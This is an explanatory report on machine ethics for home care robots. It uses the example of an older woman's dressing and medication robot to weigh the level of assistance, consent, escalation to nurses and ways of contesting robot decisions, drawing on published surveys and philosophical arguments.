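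They also don't think a robot needs free will or felt empathy. They argue that most people mean little more by free will than the ability to choose and act without much obstruction. Someone who feels another person's pain and still treats them badly has gone wrong, so they argue that what matters is making decisions that reduce the pain. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions require, such as empathy. Both claims could be true, since a machine might reach similar decisions in a different way.

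On this account, blaming a robot is useful if the robot learns from it, even if it feels nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise holds that engineers should want military robots to be able to interpret and respond to blame, since these robots are bound to make mistakes. When Mrs Brandt snaps "I was doing that!", her robot has to wait longer the next day, even if it feels no shame.

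Malle and Scheutz say that their list covers what ordinary people expect of one another and doesn't determine what "true" moral competence is. It is therefore a better guide to when people will credit a robot with competence than to when they should. People could easily be wrong about a robot's competence, because it can have some of the abilities without the others. A robot that talked fluently about morals and apologized gracefully might strike Mrs Brandt's family as thoroughly competent even if it regularly missed the signs that she wanted to be left alone.

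### Getting it right, and judging

Researchers can test whether a robot can reliably reach the right level of help without first settling what judgement is. But someone has to say which mornings went well. Mrs Brandt is the obvious person to ask, preferably straight away, because she may have forgotten by lunchtime.

The testing takes a long time. If the robot makes no mistakes on 100 mornings, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%, which could still mean nearly one bad morning a month. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 mornings without a mistake. The calculation also assumes that future mornings will be like those in the test, which a particularist would question. A situation that arises on average once a year has only about a one in four chance of occurring in 100 days. A company could collect thousands of mornings by pooling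 records from many homes, but the same pause may mean that one person wants help and that another wants to be left alone.

A robot could pass such a test and still not judge in the sense that Sparrow or Purves and colleagues mean. In the functional sense Misselhorn uses when comparing a care robot to a chess program, the robot judges even when it chooses badly. Its success rate therefore doesn't determine whether it judges, and a philosophical answer to that question doesn't predict how often it will fasten a button too soon.

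The answer does affect what Mrs Brandt can expect after a mistake. A carer who took over the buttons on the wrong morning could explain her thinking, be sorry, and accept the blame. The robot can report which facts it used and change what it does next time. If Mrs Brandt wants someone to answer for the robot's mistake, she will have to go to the people who built it or set it up.

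## What has reached use, and whether robots should be given the decision

Most of the ethical machines researchers have described are prototypes, usually run only by the people who built them. Surveys of the field give a fair idea of how far they have progressed.

### A field of prototypes

For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) searched eight library databases, followed up related work, and selected 49 papers describing 48 machines. They included papers that described an explicitly ethical system in enough detail for it to be built, so a "machine" may exist only on paper. Nearly three quarters were general proposals with no particular use. About half a dozen of the others were for medicine, and a few were for cars, engineering or war. Only Cloos's Utilibot and a household robot by Van Dang and colleagues were for care at home. Van Dang's robot scores each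 request against Asimov's laws and then obeys, refuses or suggests an alternative. The survey lists no evaluation for either robot.

About a quarter of the machines used a robot, real or simulated. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. The rest were split about equally between formal proofs and tests, so fewer than a quarter included any test. A test could be a comparison of the machine's answers with those of experts, lay people or the law. The survey has no category for trials with people who receive care. *Machine Ethics*, an overview from 2019, counts only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots of any kind. Cost is probably one reason, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* notes that large user studies are expensive and recommends simulations as a first check.

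Fewer than 17% of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey let the user give feedback, and only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to put each case into the right form first. With a robot like that, Mrs Brandt would need someone beside her to type in how she was managing her buttons, and that person could help her with the shirt instead.

Language models have since reduced the input problem, because a robot can now describe a scene itself. Research has also grown. Vishwanath (2024) systematically reviewed work on machine ethics and reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Zhong, Song and colleagues published a broader survey, *Computational Machine Ethics*, in 2025, and Krah and Tröschel published another, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*, in 2026. Testing seems to have changed less. The developers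 of SLEEC@run.time, the rule enforcer from 2026, did not measure its effect on patients.

### Robots in homes and care homes

Misselhorn wrote in 2024 that the robotic butler people often imagine, which would help an older person with everything from taking pills to getting out of bed, was not yet on the market. Researchers have tested more specialised robots in people's homes. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on a forum in Seoul that October, where a researcher from Cornell University presented a month-long study of a feeding robot in a home. A researcher from Waseda University presented humanoids that dress people and change their posture. South Korea's health ministry said it would move in stages from pilot projects in smart homes to supplying care robots, with public support for the cost.

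In a survey also presented at the forum, 32.7% of 104 people aged 65 and over wanted a robot to check on their safety while they used the bathroom or bathed, and 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. Among 115 nursing-home workers, the most popular function was walking alongside residents and supporting them to prevent falls, at 39.1%. A robot that supports someone on the way to the bathroom has to take some of their weight, so the amount of help matters a great deal in these tasks.

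Professional carers seem fairly willing to have robots around. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* reports that 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile generally rated four kinds of robot positively, especially for logistics and heavy physical work. However, this was an online survey, and the caregivers also raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight.

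A device can make decisions about help without any machine ethics. Misselhorn contrasts the Andersons' EthEl with more rigid devices, which remind the user every time or always call the doctor after three refusals. Choosing three is a moral decision, because the number determines how long a refusal stays private. Three is probably too low for a vitamin and may be dangerously high for some heart drugs. Before Mrs Brandt accepts such a device, she should find out who chose the number, whether she can change it, and who gets the call.

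Safety standards give limited guidance on these choices. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical hazards such as collisions, so a robot could meet it and still help too much. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, also covers harms such as deception, but designers have to assess the risks for their own robot. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, reported that nobody had developed relevant standards for using social robots in care settings. The European Union's AI Act will require that somebody can override or stop high-risk systems. This would apply to some care robots, for instance where the AI is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment. But the ability to stop a robot does not settle how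 much help it should give before anyone stops it, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

### Keeping robots out of moral situations

Sharkey sees something to gain both from continuing to try to build robots that behave ethically and from keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people involved. She thinks the second is more responsible, because the robots she reviewed worked only in narrow situations and often did something closer to safety than to ethics. Care is one of the areas that worry her, because a robot looking after a vulnerable older person may have to decide which of that person's activities to help with and which to prevent.

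Her advice is harder to follow than it seems, because any robot that helps must give some amount of help. Consider three dressing robots with no moral reasoning at all:

- One fastens every button as soon as Mrs Brandt puts on the shirt.
- One fastens a single button each time she presses a switch.
- One waits two minutes and then takes over.

The first robot's designer chose to give her full help every day. The third robot's designer chose a time limit, which is too short when she is practising and too long when the funeral car is outside. Only the second robot leaves the decision with her, and it needs no moral competence to do so. Sharkey's position therefore holds if it means preferring robots like the second, which is a sensible default for help with a shirt. But someone with apathy may never press the switch.

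The pill is harder, because a reminder that Mrs Brandt has to request is useless if she has forgotten the pill. Misselhorn makes this point against robots that the user controls remotely. Somebody has to decide beforehand when the reminder sounds. Following Sharkey, the designers could make the robot as simple as an alarm clock, which reminds her at eight and then stops. Such a robot will sometimes remind her of a pill she has already refused, but it will not argue with her or report her.

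Simplicity also makes it easier to find out who is responsible. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues report Sharkey's argument that people always take part in creating or training a machine, so they cannot offload their responsibility onto it. If an alarm is set for the wrong time, Mrs Brandt's family can find the person who set it. That is much harder when a robot has spent six months adjusting its own timing based on hundreds of small observations.

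### Whether anyone needs a moral machine

Sharkey questions whether moral machines work, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask why anyone should build them. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral matters, beyond safety and security, without a person's input at the time. They argue that commercial development of these robots should stop until machine ethicists can justify it.

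Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that being in a morally charged setting is different from having a moral role there. They are responding to some machine ethicists who hold that robots will inevitably enter such settings and will therefore need moral reasoning. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator, who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

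Mrs Brandt's robot could work like Corti by detecting that the pill is still in the box and passing that on. But Corti always has an operator on the line, whereas Mrs Brandt is alone with the robot at eight in the morning. The robot can tell her, tell the nurse or stay silent, and each option affects her differently. Its designers can fix the choice in advance, which would keep the robot out of a moral role. The distinction between a setting and a role is sound, and the robot need not reason about the choice, but somebody still has to make it.

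Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that preventing harm requires moral machines. Guards make lawnmowers safer, sensors do the same for lift doors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. The dressing robot that stops at 18 newtons also relies on a simple safety limit. They add that ethics covers much more than safety, so machine ethicists should either explain what makes their machines moral as well as safe or stop calling them moral.

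Over-assistance is a good answer to that challenge. A robot can fasten Mrs Brandt's third button with safe force on both Tuesday and Thursday, yet be wrong to do it on Tuesday and right on Thursday. No guard or force limit can distinguish the two cases, because the movement is identical. Making a robot safe therefore doesn't settle the moral question of whether it should help, although a person could answer that question instead of the robot.

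Another argument for moral machines is that complex robots will do things their designers cannot predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with this by restricting where such robots operate. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, makes moves its designers cannot foresee, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. A bedroom is less contained, since a funeral or a sore wrist can matter there, but designers can still restrict what the robot is able to do. If it can only hold the cloth steady, an unexpected decision will do little damage.

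They are also sceptical that moral reasoning would win public trust. The Korean survey partly supports this. The most common worry among the older people was that a robot would be difficult to use (41.3%), followed by robots touching their bodies (31.7%) and fewer people coming to see them (29.8%). Moral reasoning might help with the second worry if it made the robot ask before touching anyone, but it would not simplify the controls or bring more visitors.

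Their argument works less well against machine ethics as a whole. They criticise the view that any self-operating robot capable of harming someone needs moral reasoning, since even an internet-connected kettle would need it if harm includes leaked data. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a reply by machine ethicists, explains that people in the field disagree about which kinds of moral agency to build and where to use them, and that only some want every robot to have moral agency. Someone can want a dressing robot to weigh independence against comfort without thinking that a kettle needs moral reasoning.

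### The case for giving robots some of the decision

Paul Formosa, who defended letting a robot make Sally's tea, also defended moral machines in *Making moral machines*, a 2021 paper with Malcolm Ryan. It was the only one of the ten recent papers reviewed by Reiter and colleagues that openly advocated developing such machines. Two papers, one by Sharkey and one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, argued against developing them, and the other seven were neutral. These counts don't measure opinion across the field, because a single reviewer found the papers by following citations and left out technical work and user studies.

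A common objection to moral machines is that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. According to Reiter and colleagues, Formosa and Ryan reply that this disagreement makes the machines harder to build but not impossible. People also disagree about human moral decisions, and nobody concludes that humans should stop making them. Formosa and Ryan would judge the machines by their consequences rather than by whether each decision is correct.

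The first part of this reply is particularly convincing when the decision is how much to help. Suppose Mrs Brandt's daughter wants the robot to fasten her mother's buttons and the physiotherapist wants it to wait. The robot needs a policy even though they disagree, because it will either fasten the buttons or leave them. Letting it adjust to how Mrs Brandt is doing could be better than having it follow the preference of whichever of them spoke to the installer.

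Judging by consequences is harder, because somebody has to decide which consequences count and when to measure them. A robot that fastens every button might get excellent ratings after a week and poor ones after a year, if Mrs Brandt has lost the skill by then. Formosa and Ryan's standard would suit a trial that followed people long enough to detect such losses.

Delegating a decision can also change the people who delegate it. Reiter and colleagues cite Bonnefon and others, who argue that handing moral decisions to machines can distance people psychologically from those the decisions affect, even if the machine decides exactly as a person would. For example, a son who sets his mother's robot to repeat a reminder five times does not have to hear her refuse each time. If he were phoning her himself, he might stop after the second refusal.

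The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Reiter and colleagues also draw on Formosa and Ryan for the idea that policies could keep human oversight in morally sensitive decisions and so prevent machines from becoming fully autonomous. The two sides still disagree about which decisions are sensitive enough to need oversight. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* recommends evaluating particular systems and uses instead of AI or robots in general. Under this approach, a robot could have some freedom over when to offer help with a button but none over whether to report a refused pill. A badly timed offer annoys Mrs Brandt only briefly, and she can turn it down, but she cannot take back a report once the nurse has read it.

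### A robot that follows its user's values

Misselhorn's moral avatar gives the robot more freedom but tries to make it decide as its user would. It learns the user's priorities from her choices in invented scenarios. The design draws on the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which asks what people need to be able to do and be to flourish, such as staying healthy or forming their own idea of a good life. Designers would interview people who need care to find out which of these capabilities matter to them in daily routines, and would base the scenarios on their answers.

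One scenario concerns how often, and how obtrusively, the robot should check on someone who is not moving. A person who worries about her health might welcome frequent checks, while one who values her autonomy might find them irritating. Another scenario concerns whether the robot should constantly monitor a user's health and report to a hospital. Some users might not want their robot connected to the internet.

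For Mrs Brandt, the designers could add a scenario in which she is stuck on a button with nothing planned for the morning. Her answer would be better evidence than her behaviour, because she might sit still for reasons other than wanting help. Another reason to use scenarios, according to Misselhorn, is that a robot that worked out someone's values by watching her might violate the privacy she values.

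She argues that such a robot could protect a user's autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views. She also denies that it would take moral decisions away from the user, since it decides only when the user cannot. That may be true of the missed reminder, but it is less clearly true of the shirt, because Mrs Brandt is in the room and the robot could ask her.

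The avatar handles changing wishes well. Misselhorn expects people to value different things at different stages of life, so the robot keeps updating its profile of the user and asks them to assess its decisions. If Mrs Brandt comes to care less about buttons, she can tell it. The robot would also check itself regularly, report faults and switch itself off if it became unsafe. A dressing robot would need to shut down more carefully, because switching off with her arm halfway down a sleeve could trap her.

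It handles a loss of capacity much less well, and Misselhorn does not intend it for cognitively impaired people. Suppose Mrs Brandt's memory gets worse over two years. She starts to accept every offer of help because she no longer remembers how the buttons work, and the robot records this as a new preference for comfort. Its profile would change as she declined, but would not show when she had become unable to correct it.

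Freezing the profile at that point could hold her to priorities she no longer has. The designers could instead have the robot flag any large shift in her answers and ask someone who knows her to review it. That person could find out whether she had changed her mind or lost track of the question. But then an avatar cannot do without human carers for long, even if it was meant to let her live at home without constant supervision.

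### Agreeing in advance

A simpler way for Mrs Brandt to keep the decision is to make it beforehand. She could say in January that the nurse may hear about a missed heart tablet but not a missed vitamin, and that she wants to try each button once before the robot offers help. Hooker and Kim's rule for reporting missed medicine depends on this kind of consent. The robot then needs only a good record of what she agreed to, not moral reasoning.

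The robot can easily accommodate ordinary changes of mind. It can let her withdraw an instruction at any time, and read her instructions back to her every month in case she has forgotten them or her prescriptions have changed. It should not apply an old drug's privacy setting to a new one just because both are white tablets.

The difficult case is an instruction she gave because she expected to be confused later. She may have agreed to let the robot report a missed heart tablet, then say on a bad morning, "Don't you dare tell the nurse." Obeying her would defeat the purpose of the agreement, but telling the nurse would go against what she is saying now. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's earlier wishes should prevail over her present ones after dementia has changed her, and the robot has to act while that question is unresolved.

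A reasonable compromise is to treat touching and reporting differently. A "no" to being touched should stop the robot at once, whatever she agreed to in January, because handling her while she resists would frighten her and could injure her. For reporting, she could agree at the start that a request to cancel takes effect only if she repeats it the next day. If she were confused on one morning in 20, and each morning were independent, the chance of two confused mornings in a row would be 1 in 400. The real figure would be higher because confusion often lasts for days, for example during an infection. A longer delay would protect her better, but it would also make her wait longer when she had sincerely changed her mind.

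### Calling a carer

When the robot is unsure, it can pass the decision to a human carer. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest building machines that support ethical decisions instead of making them, and distinguish several levels of support. A machine might summarise the data, interpret them, list the possible actions or recommend one. For the pill, the robot's message could range from "today's tablet is still in the box" to "she seems confused, and I suggest that you phone her". The second message is more useful to a busy nurse, but it gives her the robot's assessment of Mrs Brandt before the nurse has spoken to her.

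Carers' time limits how often a robot can escalate decisions to them. Suppose one nurse covers 40 homes, each robot calls three times a day, and each call takes four minutes. The calls would take 480 minutes, which is a full eight-hour shift. If the robots settled two of every three cases by asking their users first, the calls would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Escalation therefore still requires the robot to judge which cases to escalate.

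Calling the nurse also takes away some of Mrs Brandt's privacy, and how much depends on how often she is confused. Suppose she refuses her pill 100 times, and the robot calls the nurse whenever it classifies a refusal as confused, meaning that she doesn't understand what she is refusing. It correctly classifies 90% of the confused refusals and misclassifies 10% of the clear ones as confused.

| Confused refusals out of 100 | Calls about confused refusals | Calls about clear refusals | Share of calls that were mistaken |
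|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 25 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |

While her memory is still fairly good, about two thirds of the calls would expose a decision she was entitled to make in private. If her memory declined, the same robot with the same settings would provide a much more reliable reason to phone her. A fixed threshold for calling is therefore likely to be wrong either at the beginning or at the end. The threshold could start high and be lowered after a carer reassesses her, and she should know when this happens.

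The total number of calls would also rise, from 14 to 30 to 50 per 100 refusals. The nurse could take this as a warning that something has changed. The cause might be worsening memory or a new drug that makes the patient drowsy, and a doctor would have to find out which. If the robot lowered its threshold by itself, it could miss a treatable cause.

### Contesting the decision afterwards

None of these designs will always get the amount of help right, so people need a way to object. Aijaz's *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* proposes a framework for challenging the decisions of machines said to reason morally. It sets out five grounds for complaint. The table lists them with examples invented for this report.

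| Ground | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The machine caused a bad outcome or violated a duty, right or principle | It carried on with the buttons after Mrs Brandt told it to stop |
| Epistemological | Its facts were false, missing, biased or out of date | It was still using a measure of her grip from before her treatment |
| Explainable | It could not explain its decision | Nobody can find out why it called the nurse |
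| Empirical | Its facts were right, but the result was not what anyone intended | It encouraged her to practise so often that she gave up |
| Evaluative | People could not give feedback, intervene or override it | She had no way to turn off the reminders |

A complaint also includes how far the effects spread, from one individual to the whole world, and which phase of the machine's development it concerns. Aijaz writes this as *P* ∩ *E* ∩ *S* ⇒ *C*, where *P* is the phase, *E* the grounds, *S* the spheres of influence and *C* the complaint. The symbol ∩ normally means the members that sets share, but phases of development and grounds for complaint share none, so it is better to read the formula as a list of what a complaint should contain.

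The checklist is practical and would work for simple care robots as well as ones that reason about ethics. Its epistemological ground suits a user whose wishes have changed, because outdated data is one of the listed faults. Mrs Brandt would only have to show that the robot was still using January's answer in June, even if that answer had been right in January. Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important, since she holds that a human's decision must take precedence over the machine's. But she doesn't settle whose decision should stand when two people override the machine, as when Mrs Brandt switches off the reminders and her daughter switches them back on.

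The framework is less useful to someone who is losing capacity. No item on the checklist covers whether the affected person could understand or challenge the decision. A third party can bring a complaint, so a daughter could do it for her mother, but the daughter may be the person who chose the settings. An independent advocate would be a better choice where one is available.

Aijaz uses imaginary examples, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest, and doesn't report a trial with people making real complaints. She acknowledges that objections usually come after a product is in use, that high-stakes settings such as healthcare may leave no time for them, and that it may be unclear which laws apply. A machine may also make millions of small decisions before anyone challenges it, because a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a whole community.

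Over-assistance is especially hard to contest for that reason. Having one button fastened for her is too minor for a formal complaint, and by the time the loss of skill is obvious, Mrs Brandt may not remember that she used to dress herself. A monthly record of what she did unaided would give her, or her chosen advocate, concrete evidence. It would also be another detailed account of her private mornings, so she should decide who may read it.
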